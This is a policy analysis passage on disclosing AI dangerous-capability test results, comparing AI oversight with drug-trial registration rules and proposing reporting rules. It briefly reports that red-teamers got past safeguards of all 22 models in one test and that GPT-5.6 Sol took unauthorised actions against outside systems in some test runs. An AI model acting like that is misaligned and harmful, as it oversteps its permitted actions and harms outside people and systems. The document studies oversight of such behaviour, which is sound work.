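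If a developer registers a test but doesn't publish the result, the missing result can suggest that the test found a dangerous capability. Suppose developers register 1,000 tests, and 100 of them find a dangerous capability. The developers withhold all 100 of those results, along with 45 of the other 900 for commercial reasons. A registered test without a published result then has a 69 percent chance (100 out of 145) of having found a dangerous capability, compared with 10 percent for a registered test chosen at random.

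But withholding a result reveals only the verdict, which is one of the safest things to publish. If developers had to publish a verdict for every registered test, there would be no missing verdicts to draw conclusions from. Developers would also need to withhold the same details for every test on a sensitive subject, whatever the result. Otherwise, an attacker could look for the tests with the most redactions and work out which methods had succeeded.

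A developer could put its detailed plans in a sealed entry, like the device registrations that NIH holds back. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of a plan, a short code computed from the document, while keeping the plan itself private. Changing a single word would produce a different code, so the developer could later prove that it had not altered the plan. But a developer could prepare ten plans, publish ten codes and later reveal only the plan that suited it. To prevent this, an outside body would have to hold the plans and check that each one led to a result.

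## Disclosure without a regulator that approves the product

A company developing a new drug must give the FDA its trial plans and data, and the agency checks that each planned trial led to a result. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. A legal requirement to get a regulator's approval before selling or releasing a product is called an approval gate. Most AI developers face no such requirement, so a critic can object that copying medicine's publication rules would leave out the regulator that makes them work.

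### What the approval gate adds to trial disclosure

Drug companies run late-stage trials mainly because they cannot sell a new drug without them. 42 CFR Part 11 only requires sponsors to register and report the trials they do run, so if approval did not depend on trials, a company could avoid disclosure by not testing. An AI developer needs no such approval to release a model, so it could avoid testing for a capability it would rather not find. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but the developers decide which tests those frameworks include.

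The FDA also influences what companies measure. Before a late-stage trial, a company can ask the agency to agree in writing to the design, the primary outcome and the analysis. Companies with rival blood-pressure drugs therefore tend to measure similar things, and doctors can compare the results. Two AI developers can build different practice networks and set different thresholds, which makes it hard to tell whose model is more dangerous.

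After the trial, FDA staff receive data on individual patients. They can redo the company's analysis and inspect the hospitals that took part, while the public register mostly shows totals for each group.

The FDA's reviews also give outsiders a second record to compare with what companies tell the public. Turner and colleagues needed those reviews to show how misleading the journal articles about antidepressants were. All 12 antidepressants in their 2008 study had been approved, but the agency has traditionally not published its reviews of drugs it didn't approve, so outsiders have had much less information about drugs that failed.

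Since 2017, NIH has required researchers to register every clinical trial it funds and report the results, even for treatments that no regulator has to approve, such as talk therapy and exercise programmes. NIH can require this because it pays for the research. A government that buys AI systems could likewise make publishing dangerous-capability findings a condition of its contracts.

### The American review framework

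Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires national security agencies to build classified benchmarks of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

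The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The president could not have created one by order alone because, as Just Security points out, the administration would have needed an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress.

An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework for these reviews was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on White House meetings about the framework, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but leaves out open-weight models. It does not clearly define those abilities or risks. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who had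 access.

The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked it to do so. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials previewed the document only to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers. Earlier that month, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

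This review does little for public disclosure. A developer can decline to take part, and the benchmarks cover hacking but not biological weapons. A developer can hardly name a classified benchmark in a public test plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluations, because these centres do not depend on AI developers for money.

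Some secrecy is reasonable, but the government could keep the test tasks secret and still publish the model's total score and the threshold.

The government began testing models before the order was issued. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Officials may therefore hold files on these models similar to the FDA's files on drugs, but outside researchers cannot use them as Turner and colleagues used the antidepressant reviews.

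#### Whether the review is really voluntary

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public lost access altogether. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and in July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

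*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion and complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed".

They have a good case for those releases, because the government did decide when the public could use the models. So although US law doesn't require approval, something close to an approval requirement has operated in practice. It has not produced the disclosure that comes with drug approval, because the government has published neither a standard nor a review. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that nobody knows what would happen if the 30 days ran out while officials and a developer still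 disagreed.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce any large-scale risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed model report, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report must include test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code also provides for evaluations by third parties.

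The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. It can ask for more information, test the model itself, and seek to have a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers. Developers have to give the public only a summary, and only when it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive details from it.

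In China, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess its security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is formally a filing, not a license, but officials review the application before launch and can hold the service back. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that warns against government vetting of AI, calls the result a licensing regime in which the government has a veto, which is a fair description of the process for public chatbots.

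But the Chinese review concentrates on forbidden political content, discrimination and similar problems, and much less on whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Models that a company uses only internally are exempt. Many AI products must pass the review, but China doesn't require the test results to be published, and officials release only lists of the services that passed.

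| | US drug approval | US Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act and Code | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company test? | Yes, to sell a new drug | No | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, for many public services |
| Who settles the measures? | The company, often with FDA agreement | National security agencies, in secret | The company, under general rules | The government, in a national standard |
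| What do officials receive? | Plans, patient data and access to trial sites | Access to the model, if the company volunteers it | A detailed model report | A security assessment |
| What can the public compare with the company's claims? | FDA reviews of approved drugs | Nothing routinely published | Nothing routinely published by the AI Office | A list of services, without test results |

A country can require public disclosure without requiring products to be approved, and vice versa. Drug approval helps outsiders check companies' claims because the FDA publishes many of its reviews.

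### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and so comes closest to the FDA's gate.
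- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but would not set binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions.

The Congressional Research Service lists another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

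Public disclosure would depend heavily on whether the new regulator had to publish its own assessments. If it approved models in secret, it would protect the public only as well as its staff judged the models, and outsiders would have little evidence for finding its mistakes.

### Why a missing gate makes detail more important

Suppose a developer reports in its summary that its model scored below the danger threshold on the network of twenty practice machines. Under an approval system, an official would have seen the score and the logs. Without that system, the summary may be the only account of the test that outsiders ever see, and an error in it could go unnoticed for years. This weakness in public summaries supports the critic's objection.

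The content of the summary matters more when no regulator approves the product. A doctor who never opens ClinicalTrials.gov still gets some protection from the FDA, which has already decided whether the drug may be sold. A hospital choosing an AI model, or a legislator deciding whether to regulate one, has no such decision to rely on. They need the developer, or someone who has read its report closely, to tell them the score, the threshold and how much effort the testers made.

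Most hospitals and legislators probably would not understand the extra detail, but they would not have to read it themselves. Most doctors do not read trial registries either. The COMPare team did the checking, and anyone could then read what it found. Specialists at universities, newspapers and rival companies could do the same for AI if developers publish enough for them to check.

### How well trial sponsors obeyed

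The need for regulatory approval has not made sponsors report on time. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had reported 41 percent on time and 64 percent at all by September 2019. The FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. The billions of dollars in penalties that Turner and colleagues described as uncollected were therefore a weak threat.

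The need for FDA approval did little to prevent late posting because a company sends its data to the agency separately from posting its results publicly. It can satisfy the agency's reviewers and still post late. Many of the trials also had nothing to do with a new product, so their sponsors were not waiting for an approval decision.

Regulatory approval was not what got trial results onto the public register, which weakens the objection that AI disclosure cannot work without a regulator that approves the product. But AI developers might ignore a duty to publish as often as trial sponsors do, so the case for copying medicine's disclosure rules is weaker too.

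A missing AI report is easier to notice than a missing trial result. Only a handful of companies release frontier models, and they announce each release, so journalists could see at once that Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out without a model report. Finding an overdue trial result requires tracking completion dates and extensions across thousands of registry entries. But if a model report appeared on time and left out one of the tests, nobody outside the company would notice without a register of tests or a source inside the company.

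### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI recently agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

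Embedded evaluation is a large improvement on ordinary outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that companies often update a system without giving outsiders a chance to reassess it. An evaluator working inside the company could learn about such an update, or about a test left out of the model report. If their agreements allowed it, embedded evaluators could also compile the full list of tests, which outsiders lack.

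Anthropic likens METR's staff to resident bank examiners, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points to on-site evaluation in nuclear power. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for government agencies with legal powers over the companies they watch, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. If a company ended such an arrangement after an unwelcome report, the evaluators could complain publicly but would have no legal right to return unless a law gave them one.

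*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 model reports and found that 68 percent were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Drug companies also pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review work, so industry money does not by itself make a review worthless. But a drug company cannot replace the FDA with a more lenient reviewer, while an AI developer can often choose another evaluator. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public.

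### Penalties for false statements

A law can also punish developers who lie. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The companies with the heaviest duties earn more than $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum for one false statement is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' revenue), whichever is higher.

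A month's delay to a major release could cost more than either, which is one reason the power to withhold approval gives officials so much leverage. A fine would also come after the release, when attackers might already have used the model.

Requiring specific figures in the report makes a ban on false statements easier to enforce, and this matters as much as the size of the fine. If a developer writes that its model is "below our threshold for concern", a prosecutor will struggle to prove the statement false, because the company could argue that it interpreted the threshold reasonably and in good faith. If the developer instead writes that the model entered thirteen of twenty machines in 6,000 attempts, one log showing entry to a fourteenth would contradict the report.

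### Whether companies act on outside findings

Publication might work without a regulator if companies fixed the problems that outsiders reported. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for evidence that companies do this. It collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Those reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, of which 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a safety hazard.

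Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86 percent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a model change or a new safeguard, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

The study shows that outsiders could confirm an adequate response in only 25 of the 179 cases. Companies did not necessarily ignore the other 86 percent, since a developer might fix a flaw quietly or include the fix in its next model without crediting the people who found it. The study also documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

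When the FDA turns down a drug application, it sends the company a letter listing the problems, which the company must address if it wants approval. An AI law could apply milder pressure by requiring a developer to reply publicly to each serious outside finding within a fixed time. The developer could reject the finding or keep a dangerous detail private, but it would have to say whether it had acted on the finding.

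Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. According to the passage quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the audits will check whether a company complies with the state's requirements for large developers. An auditor might confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without judging whether the tests were good, so the audits would only partly replace a scientific review.

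### The case for and against an FDA for AI

Some people want governments to add the pre-release check that AI lacks. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for laws requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release. It argues that these models may have new abilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Officials testing for weapons risks could, for example, use classified knowledge that a developer should never see.

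An AI regulator could also do several of the FDA's other jobs, such as requiring developers to run common tests, inspecting the raw results and rejecting weak studies. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the June order as rejecting "an FDA for AI" while starting to build what such an agency would need, a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

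One objection to requiring approval for AI models is that the science isn't ready. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, such as treating high blood pressure in adults, and a trial can test whether it works for that. A general-purpose model has no single use, and an approval would have to cover dangers that nobody has thought to test. Red-teamers at AISI also got past the safeguards of all 22 models in one large test, so a regulator that insisted on unbreakable safeguards would have approved none of them. A workable standard would have to specify how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a political decision.

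Another drawback of requiring approval is delay. A standard FDA review of a new drug takes about a year, and at the current rate AI time horizons would grow roughly tenfold in that time. They would grow about 1.2 times over a 30-day review and about 1.8 times over 90 days, the length in an earlier draft of the June order. A short review is therefore feasible, but officials would have to rely heavily on tests the developer had already run. People who think AI is advancing too fast may see the delay as a benefit.

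An approval gate would also give politicians power over information. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could extract concessions from AI companies, including limits on speech, by withholding permission to release a model. The Center for American Progress shares this worry despite its different politics, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

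This argument is strong against secret approval but weaker against approval under published rules. If a regulator had to publish its standards, the results and its reasons, a company could challenge an unfair refusal and the public could spot favouritism. A government that requires approval therefore gives the public another reason to want detailed disclosure.

METR argues that a check before release would still miss harm from models used inside the company. The SAFE AI Act's proposal to place government evaluators inside companies addresses this problem better. That would require skilled staff, but the Brennan Center notes that the federal cybersecurity agency, which shares responsibility for the new benchmarks, has lost a third of its workforce.

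*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of SB 53, presents California's approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The study calls the law a first step and says California needs better capacity to evaluate AI systems.

A legislature could go further by requiring a minimum set of tests, giving a public body the right to see the plans and raw results, and making that body publish its own assessment alongside the developer's. The main thing this body would lack is the power to stop a release. If lawmakers later added that power, the body could base its standards on several years of published tests.

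## Which trial-reporting rules carry over, rule by rule

A public body that collected AI developers' test plans and results would need rules on what developers must file. Clinical trial law suggests nine: registration before the study starts, a unique identifier, a report on every registered study, fixed data fields, deposit of the protocol and analysis plan, a deadline, a table of harms, a dated history of changes, and a duty to be truthful, backed by penalties.

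A rule carries over if lawmakers could apply it to capability evaluations by changing little more than its terminology. It needs changing if its purpose still makes sense but its current form wouldn't work. It fails if it would have no useful effect when applied to AI testing. The verdicts here cover tests of the model itself, because human uplift trials can follow medicine's registration and results rules almost unchanged.

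### Registration before the study starts

Trial sponsors name their outcomes in advance so that they can't pick a flattering one later. This rule needs changing for capability testing, because testers often discover what to measure only as they go. A developer could register exploratory work under a broad heading such as "virology" when it begins, then register a full plan for the final measurements that support a rule-out claim, much as PREP-Eval allows.

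The registration deadline also has to change. A sponsor may register a trial up to 21 days after enrolling the first participant, which does little harm when results take months. An automated AI test can finish in an afternoon, so under the same rule a developer could run the test, look at the score and then write the plan. The developer should therefore have to register the plan before starting any final runs.

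The threshold is the entry that most needs to be recorded before the results are known. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a reporting framework for AI systems in high-stakes work, requires evaluators to set pass marks before they see the scores, so that nobody can fit the mark to the result. Its developers set none in their own trial run, and they report this as a finding. A pass mark of 0.80 on every measure would have failed their system on two, and a team keen to release it could have chosen a lower mark afterwards.

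### A number for each test and each model version

Every entry on ClinicalTrials.gov has a unique code, the NCT number, which sponsors must print on the cover of the protocol they file. Anyone can use it to match a journal article to the registered plan. This rule carries over to AI, except that models change so often that each version needs its own number as well.

*Evaluation Cards* collected published AI test results in one database. One model could appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so comparing scores first required building software to match the names. Test names cause similar trouble. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" traces back to the advanced section of a version called MATH-500.

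The Code of Federal Regulations requires trial sponsors to list any other names, including serial numbers, that they have used publicly for a treatment. AI developers could do the same for their models. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reported results for "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2", the newer of two versions it had received. To use those results, readers also need to know from the developer how that checkpoint differs from the released model.

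The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. If every version had a number, readers could confirm such a statement by comparing the tested version's number with the released version's.

### A complete count of tests

Under Part 11, a sponsor must report a registered trial even if the drug failed. This rule addresses selective reporting more directly than any other. Applied to AI, it would give outsiders a complete list of tests, like the list of trials that Turner and colleagues used.

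The rule that every result must be reported carries over if AI developers publish a count of tests with a verdict for each, instead of full results. Full results could help an attacker, but the count and verdicts reveal almost nothing about methods. For each test, the developer would publish the subject, the number of runs, and whether the result was above or below the threshold. If a test had no threshold, the developer would say whether the result had raised or lowered its estimate of the risk.

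Suppose a model's average score is above the danger threshold, but scores vary enough that any single run has a 15 percent chance of falling below it. If the developer makes ten runs, the chance that at least one falls below the threshold is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 percent. The developer could mislead readers with a true figure by publishing only a run that fell below. If it also had to state that it made ten runs, readers would ask about the other nine.

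Publishing a count of whole tests helps in the same way. A report on eight biology tests, all with results below the threshold, is reassuring if the developer ran only eight. If the published count were 30, outsiders would know that 22 were missing and could ask for their verdicts.

Some developers already publish part of such a list. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its biology and chemistry tests into public tests, private tests of knowledge with both good and harmful uses, and private tests of high-risk work. It names the tests in each group without printing the private questions, and acknowledges that the tests cover only two broad abilities, knowledge and experimental design. But it doesn't show whether the developer ran other tests that the report leaves out.

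#### What to count

Defining a test is the hard part. A developer could call forty tests one "biology suite", or split one test into forty to hide a bad result. It may also run the same test on many versions of a model during training.

A workable definition of a test might be one set of tasks given to one model version for one purpose. The developer would list how many set-ups and runs each test included. Routine checks during training could share an entry with a running total. When an engineer tries things out, there may be no fixed set of tasks to count, so the developer could report the hours spent. But if the engineer found a technique that got the model past the threshold, like the one that got a model into sixteen practice machines, that result would need its own entry.

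#### Who would check the count

Automated tests use computing time, which companies track because it is expensive. An embedded evaluator could compare those records with the public count of tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with lasting access to the same model can repeat a developer's runs, which makes it harder for the developer to publish only the best ones. Repeating runs would expose a lucky score, but not a test the developer had never mentioned.

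The main reporting tools in AI do not fill this gap. None of STREAM's 28 criteria requires a list of every test, and *Evaluation Cards* can gather only what somebody has published. One of the sample answers by McCaslin and colleagues comes close. In it, an invented developer says it tested 12 chemical and biological threat scenarios but cannot describe them in detail for safety reasons.

### Fixed data fields

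Standard tables make omissions visible because a sponsor that withholds an unfavorable number has to leave its field blank. AI developers need standard tables too, but with different fields. A capability score depends on how hard the testers tried, and trial records have no field for that.

STREAM is a detailed attempt to define suitable reporting fields for chemistry and biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). McCaslin and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

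| Group | Examples of what the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Who might misuse the ability, and which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks it |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how closely graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance | The average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
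| Comparison | How human experts did, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

Part 11 has no equivalent of the last group because a trial record, unlike most model reports, contains no verdict on the product tested. When a model report gives a verdict, readers need to know how the developer reached it.

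#### What would have changed the conclusion

A falsification condition is a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. To meet this criterion fully, the developer must also say whether it registered the condition beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a developer sends two government institutes five conditions before testing and commits to raising the model's risk level if the model meets any three. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on at least two benchmarks, and another is that it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. If the model met two conditions, readers would know that it was one short of a higher risk level, which they could not learn from a statement that the risk was acceptable.

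A test can be good at ruling out a capability but poor at proving that a model has it. In another example, beginners score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test that is probably much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below that almost certainly lacks expert skill, but one that scores above it might have that skill, so the developer has to run harder tests.

### How model reports score

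*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had worked on STREAM. They chose some of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, before STREAM came out.

In the overall tally, eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report. Results for individual tests were weaker. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

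Missing details can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick every correct answer. There, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent, so the easier format had probably hidden an improvement.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

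The seven unmet criteria include sample questions, full elicitation details and falsification conditions. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold some details to avoid helping attackers or competitors. That could explain missing prompts, but a falsification condition can be a few thresholds, which are among the safest things to publish. Some developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than follow a fixed rule. Reed and colleagues would still like those developers to publish an indicative list, which the developers could revise later.

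#### The wider record

*Evaluation Cards* covers far more material, with about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. A computer checks which details accompany each result. The gaps are large:

- 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and measure that it checked lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the token limit.
- None of the results for AI agents included the plan for the test or its limits.
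- Where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and test, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6 percent on average.
- The median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of its documentation.
- No entry contained a link to a preregistered plan.

Only one party had reported results for 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. A reader who sees only one score therefore has reason to be cautious.

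These figures cover AI tests of all kinds, so they are weaker evidence about dangerous-capability findings than Reed and colleagues' study is. Some results come from leaderboards, which rank models and often give little besides a score. A developer's own report may contain settings that are missing from the database.

#### Newer reports

Reed and colleagues have the impression that model reports have become more detailed over time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) supports this. Its developers ran each automated test three times in full and allowed up to 65,536 tokens per model call. On three biology tests, they recorded refusals separately from wrong answers, which helps readers distinguish refusal from inability to answer.

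Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic stopped disclosing some details about training data contaminated with test questions. The analysis found similar limitations in the OpenAI and Google reports it reviewed.

Quality also varies widely between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and put OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of tests and more varied outside testing. It failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The University of Cambridge reports that developers of only four of 13 highly autonomous AI agents disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

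### Depositing the plan

Sponsors file the protocol and analysis plan so that readers can compare what the researchers did with what they intended. Part 11 lets sponsors black out only personal and commercial details. An AI developer's plan may contain dangerous questions or a working attack method, so the redaction rule needs to change. The developer could deposit the full plan with an outside body and publish a version without the dangerous parts.

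Trial sponsors must also file amendments to the protocol. A red team may change its approach several times an hour, so a formal amendment for each change would be pointless. For this kind of testing, the developer should deposit the team's log of what it tried and in what order.

The outside body would hold material that criminals and competitors want. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage this risk with methods common in other industries. These include accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms on company premises, records of who opened each file, and limits on what each reviewer can see.

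Reviewers also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outside body that received hundreds of pages of logs a few days before release could confirm that the developer had submitted them, but it probably could not check whether they supported the developer's conclusion.

### The deadline

A deadline stops sponsors from delaying bad results. Part 11's one-year deadline is too long for AI because the developer may have replaced the model by then. Developers should publish their first results by the day of release, then report again at regular intervals and when a model changes substantially.

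Two of Part 11's smaller timing rules would be more useful. A sponsor can file its primary results first and add secondary outcomes once it has collected the data for them. An AI developer could likewise publish its main tests at release and add slower ones later. Part 11 also gives a sponsor 25 days to correct or address an error it finds in its results. A similar limit would suit AI developers, perhaps with a shorter period for errors that affect a claim to have ruled out a dangerous capability.

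### The table of harms

The rule on reporting participants' symptoms needs changing because most capability evaluations have no participants. It should instead cover unauthorised actions against outside people and systems, like those in the incidents of 2026.

Trial sponsors must say over what period they collected reports of harm, whether they looked for it systematically, and how many people were at risk. An AI developer could likewise state which dates its log search covered, how it searched, and how many runs it included.

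If an AI law copied Part 11's 5 percent cut-off for reporting less serious events, a developer could omit unauthorised actions like GPT-5.6 Sol's, which occurred in about 3 percent of its runs in AISI's tests. The law should therefore treat every unauthorised action against an outside system as serious.

### A dated history of changes

The rule that earlier versions of a record stay public carries over, and it is more useful for AI because models change quickly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that major model updates rarely lead to updated documentation, and that version histories are haphazard or missing.

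A permanent history with fixed fields would also show when a company stopped reporting something, because a blank would appear next to the earlier entry. Without one, outside analysts had to work out that Anthropic no longer disclosed some details about contamination.

Trial sponsors must verify their records at least once a year. For AI models still in use, checking records every three to six months would make more sense, with an immediate update if someone disproves a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

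### Truthfulness and penalties

The duty to report truthfully carries over, because people rely on the record and a false one can do more damage than none. However, a lie is less likely to be discovered when no regulator routinely sees the evidence.

AI law could apply Part 11's ban on any false or misleading information to facts such as the number of runs, the score and the date of registration. It could apply the good-faith standard in California's SB 53 to judgements, such as a conclusion that the risk is low, because honest experts can disagree about them. It would also need larger penalties than SB 53's.

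NIH checks trial records for apparent errors, but a sponsor that complies with this review can still face prosecution. Similarly, a developer that deceives its reviewer should not be able to use the reviewer's signed attestation as a defence.

### A sample record

Suppose a developer tests a new model, Heron 3, with the 200 virology questions and the threshold of 150 correct answers described earlier. The table uses invented details to show what the developer might publish and what an outside body might hold.

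| Item | Public record | Confidential record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Test BIO-0147; Heron 3, version 3.0.2, released May 10, 2027 | Codes for the exact weights and safety filters |
| Registration | Plan filed April 6; first final run April 12 | The full plan and the time it arrived |
| Subject | Solving problems in virology laboratory work, as a test of expert advice to beginners | All 200 questions and the answer key |
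| Threshold | An average of 150 or more would trigger extra safeguards | The reasons for choosing 150 |
| Elicitation | Two testers, 240 hours; refusal training removed; 200,000 tokens per question; 31 practice runs on 50 separate questions | Prompts, tools and transcripts |
| Final runs | 12 started and 10 counted; software crashed in 2 | Logs of all 12, with partial scores |
| Result | Average 130 (95% interval 126 to 134); lowest run 122, highest 138; below the threshold | Scores by question and topic |
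| Human comparison | Twelve virologists averaged 142 | Their qualifications and individual scores |
| All biology tests of this version | 7 registered; 6 below the threshold; 1 stopped early for lack of graders | Partial results of the stopped test |
| Incidents | None found in an automated search of all 43 logs | Search terms and flagged passages |
| Changes | May 2: average corrected from 131 to 130 after a marking error | Old and new marks |
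| Outside statement | Reviewer read every question and log; accepts the conclusion for beginners; considers the evidence too weak for trained virologists | Detailed notes |

An attacker would learn that the model answers about 65 percent of the questions correctly, but not which ones. Other readers could do much more with the public record, such as check whether the two crashed runs might have changed the verdict. The ten counted runs total 1,300 correct answers. If both crashed runs had scored a perfect 200, the average would have been 1,700/12, or about 142, which is still below the threshold.

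The stopped test is harder to judge. The developer may have run out of graders, as it said, or it may have stopped because the model was doing too well. Only the outside body can see the partial results, so it should say in its statement whether they support the developer's explanation.

### Objections

#### Box-ticking

*Audit Cards* (2025) warns that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to game audits and influence the reporting. They may learn to fill in a form without telling readers much, and a longer form could just lead them to write more standard phrases.

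McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing specific questions. They ask for details such as the expertise of the people who wrote the test questions and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than asking whether a report describes how a test was developed. Five people also used a late draft to score two real reports, and the team clarified unclear wording.

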